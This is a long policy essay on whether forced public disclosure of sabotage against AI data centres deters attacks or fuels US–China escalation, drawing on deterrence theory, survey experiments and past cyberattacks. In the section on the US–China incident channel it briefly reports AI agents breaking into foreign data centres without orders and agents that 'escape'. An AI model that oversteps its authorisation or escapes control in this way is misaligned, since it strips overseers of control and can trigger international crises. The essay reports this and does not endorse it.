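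But satellite images reveal an attack only if someone looks at the right place at the right time. When Epoch AI updated its page on the Ulanqab campus on 30 October 2026, its latest image was from 6 May. Satellite companies take many more pictures than Epoch AI uses, and an analyst could buy older ones after hearing a rumour. In Indiana that rumour would probably start when a local reporter covered the emergency response, but in Inner Mongolia censors might remove it before anyone abroad saw it. Epoch AI also finds sites of less than 100 megawatts harder to spot, and it lowers its usual size threshold outside the United States to include more of them.

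So satellites would narrow the gap for explosions and large fires, but not for sabotage that leaves the building intact. They also can't reliably identify the victim. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own the chips at the Ulanqab campus but labels this "speculative", so if a fire destroyed one of the halls, outsiders would see the damage but have to guess whose AI models it had delayed.

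## How forced disclosure could raise or lower the risk of escalation

When a company announces that somebody has sabotaged its data centre, its government may have to respond in public before officials have decided whether to. Political scientists and AI strategists disagree about whether that makes a wider conflict more likely. The announcement could push leaders into retaliating, but an attacker who expected the sabotage to be announced might never attack. The announcement could also change very little until somebody names the attacker.

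### Soviet pilots over Korea

Soviet pilots fought American ones for most of the Korean War, and both governments hid it. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), US intelligence agencies had concluded by early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. The US government kept this secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

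Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, calls this collusion, although the two sides never needed an explicit deal. He argues that leaders in a limited war mainly fear that hawks at home may demand retaliation for any open provocation and that the enemy may misjudge how far they mean to go. Hiding an intervention helps with both. The public sees no provocation, while the enemy government, which usually detects the intervention anyway, sees an opponent who will fight but wants to keep the war small. If that government also keeps quiet, it signals that it wants to avoid escalation too, according to Hudson Institute's review of the book, *Secret Wars*. The secrecy therefore mostly keeps the intervention from the public, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019).

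If Amazon had to announce an attack on New Carlisle, the American public would learn of it at once, and hawks in Congress could demand a response. Washington could no longer show restraint by saying nothing, so the attacker would find American intentions harder to read. Beijing might also take the company's statement for an official accusation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power.

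In a review of Carson's book in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), Jessica Weeks notes that, on his account, a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret if the others who know it stay quiet too. She criticises him for not explaining when they will. Weeks was thinking of other countries, but after an attack on a private data centre, the others would include lawyers, lenders, customers and satellite companies. If the company must disclose the attack within days, a president has little reason to keep it secret and may prefer to announce it first to avoid looking passive.

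Carson best answers this argument in his reply to the reviewers. He says press coverage of a covert operation weakens a government's control over escalation but does not remove it. Refusing to acknowledge an operation can still signal restraint even when newspapers report it, as they did American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s. Coverage can also reassure hawks that their leader is doing something. After an attack on a data centre, a president could let the company's announcement stand, say the investigation continues, and never accuse anyone.

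Silence can also be dangerous in a democracy. Weeks points out that a leader who hides a conflict may look weak, and that voters may feel cheated if the story leaks. If a president concealed an attack on Anthropic and the press found out six months later, the public would be angry about the cover-up as well as the attack. The pressure to retaliate might be greater than if the company had announced the attack when it happened.

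It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to an attack on frontier compute. Another reviewer, John Schuessler, reports that it correctly explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. But these interventions came in wars that had already started, and Schuessler argues that the great powers involved could accept losing them. He doesn't expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. If both governments believed that the leader in AI would dominate the other, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, their rivalry would resemble a war over Taiwan more than the air war over Korea. An attack in Indiana would also hit American territory, whereas the Soviet pilots in Korea were fighting over a third country.

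### Expected exposure as a deterrent

An attacker could not expect Amazon to keep quiet about an attack on New Carlisle, as Syria did about what it had lost at al-Kibar. An attacker who expects publicity must also expect sanctions, angry allies and a victim whose voters demand a response. That domestic pressure, which Carson sees as a danger after an attack, would also help prevent one by making the threat of retaliation more believable.

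Private ownership currently weakens that threat in another way. The US government has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems or to punish attacks on them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with AI and security experts. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that sabotage carries an acceptable risk. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, largely classified policy on how to respond and a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific. Publicity about an attack would make such a declaration harder for the government to ignore, since everyone would know about the attack and could watch the response.

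The proponents of MAIM also want much of this rivalry to happen in the open, but it is the threat of sabotage that they want to publicise. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use this threat to demand inspections of each other's AI projects, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics who say the proposal lacks clear limits. One limit, they say, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They add that vague limits can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that limit lies.

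Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require the public to learn about each act of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe an early attack as a way to tell a rival government that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. They also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because a state has less reason to start a project that it expects somebody to disable.

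Forced disclosure could weaken MAIM by making attacks less common, because a government racing for dominance has less to fear if exposure frightens off saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that exposure will become less damaging to saboteurs, since they regard a bid for dominance as the real aggression and expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once those governments understand the danger. Until then, a saboteur would have to justify hacking or burning down an American company's property to people who regard training AI as ordinary business.

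Exposure is least likely to deter the attackers who most fear American AI. Patell and Guest warn that a government might risk even nuclear war to stop American AI if it thought the technology threatened its country's survival. They think most governments would be much less certain of the danger, though, and the prospect of sanctions could still be enough to deter those. Deterrence also has no effect on a saboteur who expects the victim to mistake the attack for a bug. If the threat of retaliation fails to prevent an attack, the victim's government has to retaliate or lose credibility.

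### While nobody names the attacker

A company can announce a hack without naming the hackers, even if it knows who they were. A sceptic about the importance of disclosure could argue that without a name, the government has no obvious target, and officials can use the uncertainty to delay a decision for as long as they like.

Gekker and colleagues offer some support for this, saying that the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to produce proof that will convince the public. Officials might therefore know the culprit and still truthfully say that they couldn't prove it. Attackers can deny everything, and denial also has legal uses. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops. If a state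 never admitted to destroying a data centre, others would find it harder to cite the attack as a precedent.

The weakness of this view is that suspicion spreads without proof. The press linked Amazon's outage in the Gulf to Iran before Amazon had mentioned drones. If saboteurs damaged an American AI campus during a dispute with China, many Americans would blame China the same day. A security firm or an insurer may also publicly name a suspect at any time.

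A president under pressure to name the attacker could also accuse the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another state's coding style and communications. Waiting might give officials better evidence, but Weeks expects a president's opponents to sound the alarm at any sign of passivity, so publicity limits how long a government can hesitate.

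### Two per cent or two and a half

Suppose, using invented figures, that if an attacker expects secrecy, there is a 20 per cent chance that it attacks and then a 10 per cent chance that the victim's government retaliates. If the attacker expects publicity, the chance of an attack falls to 5 per cent, but the chance of retaliation after one rises to 50 per cent. Publicity is slightly more dangerous in this example, because it raises the chance of an attack followed by retaliation from 2 per cent (0.20 × 0.10) to 2.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.50).

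Publicity is safer than secrecy if it reduces the chance of attack by a larger factor than it increases the chance of retaliation. Here it makes attacks four times less likely but retaliation five times more likely, so secrecy is safer. The two options would be equally risky if, under publicity, the chance of retaliation were 40 per cent instead of 50, or the chance of attack were 4 per cent instead of 5. A one-point error in the attack estimate therefore matters as much as a ten-point error in the retaliation estimate.

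No analyst can distinguish a 4 per cent chance of attack from a 5 per cent chance. Researchers can ask people how they would want their government to respond to an attack, as the next section describes, but they can rarely observe the attacks that a government considered and dropped for fear of exposure. The comparison therefore depends on how strongly the prospect of exposure deters attacks, which is also the hardest of these quantities to measure.

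The calculation also assumes that the attacker correctly predicts whether the attack will become public. The chance of an attack depends on that prediction, while the chance of retaliation depends on whether the attack actually becomes public, so there are four possible combinations of prediction and outcome.

| What the attacker expects | Chance of attack and retaliation if the attack stays secret | Chance if it becomes public |
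|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20% × 10% = 2% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Publicity | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 5% × 50% = 2.5% |

The most dangerous case is an attacker who expects secrecy and is wrong. A planner could make that mistake by assuming that an attack on New Carlisle would stay as quiet as the strike on al-Kibar, without considering that Amazon's lawyers might require disclosure or that Anthropic's customers might notice an outage. The safest case is an attack that the attacker expected to become public but that stays secret. No government could rely on that for long, because attackers would learn from undisclosed attacks that secrecy was possible. Rival governments should therefore know about American disclosure duties before a crisis, because a disclosure that the attacker didn't foresee can't deter the attack but can still provoke retaliation.

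Uncertainty about the attacker can lower or raise the risk of escalation under publicity. Suppose the 50 per cent chance of retaliation combines a 62.5 per cent chance that the government names a state as the attacker and an 80 per cent chance that it then retaliates. If the chance of naming a state fell to 25 per cent, the chance of retaliation would fall to 20 per cent and the overall risk under publicity to 1 per cent, half the risk under secrecy. But an attacker that expected to remain unnamed would have less to fear from publicity. If this raised the chance of attack from 5 to 15 per cent, the overall risk would be 3 per cent, higher than in the original example.

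These figures also leave out the harm from the attack itself. If that harm counts as 1 and the additional harm from retaliation as H, the expected harm is 0.20 + 0.02H with secrecy and 0.05 + 0.025H with publicity, so secrecy is better only if H is above 30. H would be far below 30 for a retaliatory hack that ruined a comparable Chinese data hall, and far above 30 for a war between nuclear powers. On these figures, someone who expects retaliation to stay limited should therefore prefer publicity, and someone who fears that it would lead to war should prefer secrecy.

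### The time between detection and publication

After a company recognises an attack and before anyone publishes it, governments have some of the privacy that Carson thinks helps them limit a war. This interval may last only a few hours after a drone strike on a busy cloud region. A listed American company that has been hacked has several days to disclose it, and the Attorney General can extend that deadline by months. If somebody spoils a training run and the owner never recognises it, the interval doesn't begin.

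Investigators could use this time to identify the attacker, so that the president would know more when reporters started asking questions. Officials could agree with the company on a statement that was true but didn't accuse anyone. They could also brief the intelligence committees of Congress in closed session. Carson suggests that telling a committee about covert retaliation can show its hawkish members that the president is doing more than it seems.

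The government could also choose its response before the public demanded one. In a 2020 reply to his reviewers, Carson cited recent clashes between the United States and Iran as evidence that governments see a covert reaction as a sign of wanting to calm things down and an overt one as an invitation to a wider conflict. A covert response is easier to choose while the attack itself is still secret. Officials could also tell the suspected government what they knew, what the company was about to announce and what would happen after another attack.

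Taking this time also has drawbacks. The attackers could use a private warning to remove evidence, and other companies with the same weakness would remain exposed because nobody had told them. If the news leaked during this period, the government would face the accusation of a cover-up that Weeks describes.

Washington may also have less time than Beijing to respond before an attack becomes public, because Chinese operators must report serious incidents to the state within hours and most American companies have no comparable federal duty yet. If a US company doesn't want to delay its public filing, the government could learn of the attack from the news.

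### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's text, published the next day, referred to AI incidents (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

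Before the summit, negotiators' proposal included telling the other side when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

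The planned US-China AI incident channel would be most useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre without orders from Washington. A warning before the Chinese owner or government announced the break-in could persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Such a warning depends on the AI company telling its own government in time, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia's government about the Medicare intrusion. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

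Deliberate sabotage is a harder case. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. A bomb or an ordinary hack might fall outside both categories. If Washington used the channel anyway to ask whether China had damaged a site in Indiana, Beijing would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so Washington would learn almost nothing. A confession would be more informative, but it might be false about whether the attack was deliberate. After the break-ins by American AI agents in 2026, a government that had ordered an attack could plausibly claim that one of its own agents had escaped.

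Calling Beijing to ask about the attack before the company published might still help. Washington would show that it hadn't yet decided to retaliate, and Beijing could prepare a measured public reply instead of reacting to a headline. The two governments could also agree on what neither would say publicly.

### Why threats of sabotage may fail anyway

Some critics of MAIM doubt that it would keep the peace even if every government could control what the public learned. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them (unmistakable red lines, visible threats, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules) and that the other three are doubtful. A rival can advance gradually towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. An attack may also achieve little, because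 the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. The victim can also threaten to retaliate, which may deter the saboteur instead of the rival it hoped to deter.

Jason Ross Arnold's main concern in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is poor observation. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. Or it might miss a rival's better algorithm and do nothing while the rival pulled ahead. If each side fears that the other is about to attack on bad information, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but say any race to superintelligence would create them, with or without MAIM. They see inspections and agreed limits as the remedy.

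Corporate disclosure makes observation slightly easier, because rivals can check their spies' reports against company filings. But Arnold considers chips, computing power and data centres unreliable measures of progress, and cites the surprise DeepSeek caused in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors. A filing about a damaged data hall would reveal even less about how close the hall's tenant was to superintelligence.

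Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. The RAND researchers argue that a state afraid of sabotage may as well continue its project, because halting it would lose the project just as sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend money on protection, and can steer it away from the riskiest methods.

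Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM altogether and instead promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI sites, and make it difficult for rivals to tell how far its projects had advanced. They call this risky. Listed companies' filings would also make it harder to conceal the projects' progress.

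## What experiments and past exposures show about retaliation

The evidence on retaliation comes from experiments that ask people how their government should respond to hypothetical attacks, and from what governments did after hackers or drones hit ordinary companies. There is no publicly known case of a state deciding whether to retaliate for sabotage of a frontier AI project.

Most of the surveys are vignette experiments. Researchers write several versions of a short news story, give each respondent one version at random and ask how the country should respond. If two versions differ in a single detail, any difference in the average answers that is too large to be chance comes from that detail.

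Survey experiments can compare an attack where the attacker's identity is certain with one where it is in doubt. This helps in studying forced disclosure, since a company can announce a hack without naming the hackers. The experiments can't compare a public attack with a secret one, because every respondent has just read about the attack.

### Doubt about the attacker

In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Hedgecock and Sukin surveyed the American public, varying whether an attack was a hack or a physical strike, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and how long it took to find out. Covertness, their term for certainty and timing together, changed support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage did. Long delays and doubtful attribution both reduced support, for physical attacks and hacks alike. If voters reason like this about a burnt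 data hall, they would demand little retaliation as long as nobody could say who had burnt it.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which 2,025 Americans saw the government's certainty as a percentage. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), a typical question might pair an attack that intelligence sources were 70 per cent sure came from China with one that they were 40 per cent sure came from Britain. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but *Cyberattacks and public opinion* also shows that the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's party. Respondents gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals. Voters would give China little after damage to an American AI campus, so weak evidence might restrain them less than the average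 result implies.

An older experiment found no such effect. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, told 2,000 people recruited online that Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" behind a cyberattack, and the wording made no appreciable difference. They suspect that respondents couldn't tell the two phrases apart, which seems likely, since 40 and 70 per cent are much easier to distinguish. When both parties backed the assessment, support for sanctions, for a similar cyberattack and for airstrikes each rose by about 6 percentage points.

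A government that denies an attack can also create doubt. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus, 2024) reports three experiments using a scenario in which a foreign navy sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Independent observers identified the attacker, which then either claimed or denied responsibility. With Iran as the attacker and 954 respondents, a denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, support for airstrikes by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent. With Qatar, a friendlier country, the effect was about 50 per cent larger.

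In the third experiment, the story added eyewitnesses, satellite images and intelligence from several governments, all pointing to Iran. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and fell just short of statistical significance. Pischedda and Cheon (2023) asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base in *Does plausible deniability work?* and also found no significant difference between a claimed and a denied Russian attack.

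A denial seems to help the attacker most when there is little evidence. An American company's SEC filing can contain very little, but weeks of analysis by security firms and journalists could then remove much of the denial's protection.

### Hacks, bombs and deaths

Voters seem to react less strongly to hacking than to bombing. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that one reason is that people expect hacks to be slow to discover and hard to trace. People were also less likely to support retaliation for physical attacks with those features.

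Support for retaliation is higher when a cyberattack kills people. Kreps and Das gave half of their respondents a story in which hackers caused deadly meltdowns at nuclear power plants, and the other half one in which hackers drained money from banks. The meltdowns raised support for airstrikes by about 32 points. Overall support was about a third, which implies roughly 17 per cent after the bank thefts and 49 per cent after the meltdowns. The amount of harm mattered much less than the kind. Raising the stolen sum from $3 billion to $30 billion, or the deaths from hundreds to thousands, added almost 4 points, which just missed statistical significance.

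An attack on an AI campus would probably be more like the bank thefts, because few people work on site and sabotaging a training run would injure nobody. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021, *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*) found that only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for military strikes in the United States, Britain and Israel. Anger explained the reaction better than fear did. A fire that killed two night-shift technicians might therefore provoke more demand for retaliation than a hack that destroyed a year of Anthropic's work.

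The studies disagree, however, about whether economic damage affects support for retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an attack at once. Americans preferred to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks, but they became more willing to escalate as economic damage and deaths mounted. They chose about the same retaliation for billions of dollars of damage as for several deaths, according to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, a journalist's summary of the work. Hedgecock and Sukin found that support was high whatever the scale of the attack. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters here because a campus like New Carlisle costs tens of billions of dollars.

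West Point cadets answered deniable attacks more often but more mildly. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 of them a story about an armed attack or a cyberattack that caused casualties among American soldiers and civilians in Somalia. The attacker was Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. After a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent of cadets chose a response that crossed a new threshold, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. Such responses included answering a hack with physical force or punishing the sponsor instead of the insurgents.

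Part of that gap comes from the method, because no response on the list counted as escalation after an armed attack by Iran's own army. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would produce. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents used a cyberattack, 54 per cent of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. When the same insurgents used weapons, 9 per cent did, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Most cadets still did not favour a physical attack on Iran. About 27 per cent did when its army was responsible, and only 7 per cent did when insurgents with known ties to Iran were.

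About a third of the cadets chose to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that retaliation for hacking stays online. But the cadets were reading about wounded or dead soldiers, and cadets are generally more hawkish than civilians. Voters reading about ruined chips might well be less willing to use force.

### Companies as targets

Among these experiments, only Leal and Musgrave's clearly varied whether the victim was a company or part of the government. According to Inkstick Media, whether hackers had hit a business, a hospital or the military mattered less than the fact that they had attacked. This suggests that private ownership alone would not make voters indifferent to an attack on New Carlisle. But this is one result about hacking in general, and respondents might feel differently about a company worth $2 trillion than about a hospital.

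The victims differ in the other experiments, but the researchers didn't set out to test ownership. Bloch and McManus's tankers were commercial ships, and companies own most American banks and many nuclear plants. Kreps and Das can't tell whether people reacted to the deaths or to the owner, although the deaths are a much more likely explanation.

None of these experiments tested whether people react differently when a company, rather than the president, announces the attack. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos come closest, asking how private satellite images, which can confirm or contradict officials, affect support for leaders and their foreign policies. A president who had played down a fire that satellites then showed to be an attack could lose support. But approval of a leader isn't the same as a wish to retaliate. Amazon or Anthropic would also have a stake in the story, unlike a satellite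 company, so some respondents might trust its account less.

### Google, Sony Pictures, Viasat and F5

Google learned in mid-December 2009 that hackers had broken in and stolen intellectual property. On 12 January 2010 it announced on its blog that the attack had come from China, that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted, and that the hackers had apparently wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It did not accuse the Chinese government. Google had already briefed the State Department, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked Beijing for an explanation the same day as the announcement. Beijing denied involvement. The US government imposed no sanctions, but Google went further, saying it would no longer censor its search results in China. In March it moved the service to Hong Kong.

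The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures revealed the attack themselves. On 24 November 2014 a threatening message appeared on employees' screens, and the press reported it within hours. The hackers destroyed data and published films, salaries and private emails. In December they threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and Sony cancelled the release. On 19 December the FBI publicly blamed North Korea, which denied it. President Barack Obama promised a proportional response and two days later called the attack "cyber vandalism", not an act of war. He imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015.

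The United States may also have retaliated without acknowledging it. North Korea's small internet connection failed for several hours on 22 and 23 December. The White House never said whether the United States was responsible, but Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House homeland security committee, suggested the following March that the outage had been a response. If he was right, Obama combined a public penalty with an unacknowledged one, much as Carson's theory of secrecy would predict.

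On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe belonging to customers of Viasat, an American satellite company. The Ukrainian military used the service, as did a German wind-turbine maker, which lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. Customers noticed the outage at once, and Viasat soon said a cyberattack had caused it. On 10 May the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia and condemned the attack. They had already imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion, so nobody can say how they would have responded to the hack alone.

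In a more recent case, the Attorney General let F5, a Seattle company whose equipment directs and protects internet traffic, delay its SEC filing about a breach. F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had been in its systems. They had taken source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The public learned of the breach on 15 October, 67 days after F5 did. F5 didn't name the state, but Bloomberg soon reported that investigators suspected Chinese hackers, which Beijing denied. The federal government ordered its agencies to update or disconnect F5 equipment, but it accused nobody when the news came out.

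| Company | Who spoke first | Time until the public knew | Time until the US government publicly blamed a state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009–10 | The company | About 4 weeks after discovery | No formal accusation | A request for an explanation |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | The attackers, then the press | The same day | 25 days | Sanctions after 39 days, and perhaps a covert reply |
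| Viasat, 2022 | Customers, then the company | The same day | 75 days | Condemnation, on top of existing sanctions |
| F5, 2025 | The company | 67 days after discovery | No accusation at the time | Orders to secure federal systems |

In the two cases where the company spoke first, Google and F5, the government never made an accusation that would have called for a penalty. A company's announcement may leave officials free to do little, but the type of attack explains the difference at least as well. Governments tend to treat theft like that at Google and F5 as ordinary spying, whereas the attacks on Sony and Viasat were destructive. North Korea was also easy to punish because the United States hardly traded with it.

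None of the four exposures led to an acknowledged military response, but four cases are too few to rule one out. If such exposures led to military retaliation 30 per cent of the time, four in a row without any would still happen about one time in four. The sample is also selective, since it leaves out attacks that nobody discovered and attacks that governments decided against because they feared the reaction.

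### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a closer match for sabotage of a training run, because Iran learned from private security firms that someone had been deliberately wrecking its centrifuges. From late 2011, hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic until customers couldn't use them. The attacks grew in September 2012, three months after The New York Times described the American and Israeli role in Stuxnet. In August 2012, a virus erased about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. US officials blamed Iran for both the bank attacks and the virus.

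In 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks. A leaked National Security Agency document described the attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran never admitted to them. If the agency was right, Iran responded to the sabotage of its most important technical project more than a year after discovering it, with cyberattacks on companies. Because of the delay, neither side had to manage a crisis.

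Stuxnet is an imperfect guide to how Beijing or Washington would respond to an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons and much weaker armed forces than the countries it suspected, so it had good reason to respond mildly. It also faced sanctions and the killing of its scientists, which may have angered it more than the damage to its centrifuges.

### Data centres for data centres

Russia struck Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, and Ukraine followed with five strikes on Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October. This is the clearest example so far of retaliation in kind against commercial computing sites. Ukraine responded to physical strikes with its own, whereas most respondents in the surveys preferred a hack as the response to a cyberattack.

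The order of events is weaker evidence of cause than it seems. The OwenCloud hack, claimed by a group linked to Ukraine's security service, came more than two years before the Russian strikes. Ukraine had also been sending drones against refineries and factories deep inside Russia for years, and it might have added data centres to its targets anyway. The best evidence of motive is the unnamed official's remark that Ukraine wanted to show it could do the same, but any government would rather describe strikes on taxi apps and banks as retaliation than as its own initiative.

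The exchange suggests that retaliation can stay within one type of target and still disrupt ordinary people's lives. If the sites had trained frontier models for the rest of the world, the retaliation would have affected other countries too.

### Washington and the strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Gulf sites belonging to Amazon, one of America's largest companies. The main accounts of the strikes describe no separate American reprisal for the damage to Amazon. The United States was already bombing Iran, in a war that had begun the day before.

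Egypt Independent reported that American forces attacked an Iranian data centre during the conflict. The attack may have been retaliation in kind, but it may equally have been a routine strike in a campaign that was hitting Iran's communications anyway. The damage alone would not show which it was.

This is a weak test of whether attacks on companies lead to escalation, because it happened during a war. In peacetime, a president would have to decide whether the loss of an Amazon building justified using force. On 1 March the president had already decided to use force for other reasons, so the strikes on Amazon could at most have changed the choice of targets. If American forces were hitting 200 targets a day and added two in response to Amazon's losses, even an analyst with a full list of American strikes couldn't pick out the two.

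A foreign government can therefore learn little from the absence of a visible reprisal about how the United States would react to an attack in Indiana. The United States was using far more force than Amazon's losses could have called for, so the absence isn't evidence of restraint. It also doesn't show that attacks on companies are safe, because the damaged buildings were outside the United States.

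### Players and presidents

Presidents can want a different response from the one the public favours in polls. The SolarWinds case allows a rough comparison. Russian spies used the company's software to get into American agencies and companies, and the security firm FireEye exposed the campaign in December 2020 after finding hackers in its own network. A survey that Sukin and Hedgecock ran at the time found the public highly sceptical of retaliation, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, even though politicians in both parties were calling for it. In April 2021 President Joe Biden blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

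The measures show that officials may retaliate even when voters are lukewarm about it. They don't prove that Biden ignored the public, because they were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election and stopped far short of force. The gap between officials and voters could be wider in a crisis over AI, because intelligence agencies would know much more than the public about what work the sabotage had delayed.

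Wargames come closer to real decisions because players have to choose and then face the other side's response. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players. Players who believed they could hack the enemy's nuclear command systems were more dangerous than those who feared being hacked, because their confidence encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Those who feared being hacked didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. A planner who was sure that nobody would detect the sabotage of a training run could make a similar mistake, and could learn from the company's disclosure that the sabotage had been detected.

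In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Marks (2019) reported in The Washington Post that two studies had found that states very rarely escalate cyber conflicts, let alone move from hacking to conventional force. Schneider wrote the same year that researchers were close to agreeing that cyberattacks aren't unusually escalatory.

Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, objects that this record comes from the wrong circumstances, because no state has used cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. He argues that academic research gives no grounds for confidence that such operations would calm such a crisis. His objection is stronger for AI. In most of the recorded hacks, the victim lost money or secrets, which a government can absorb. A government that believed a hack had just ended its lead in the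 technology that would decide its security might respond with more than sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats.
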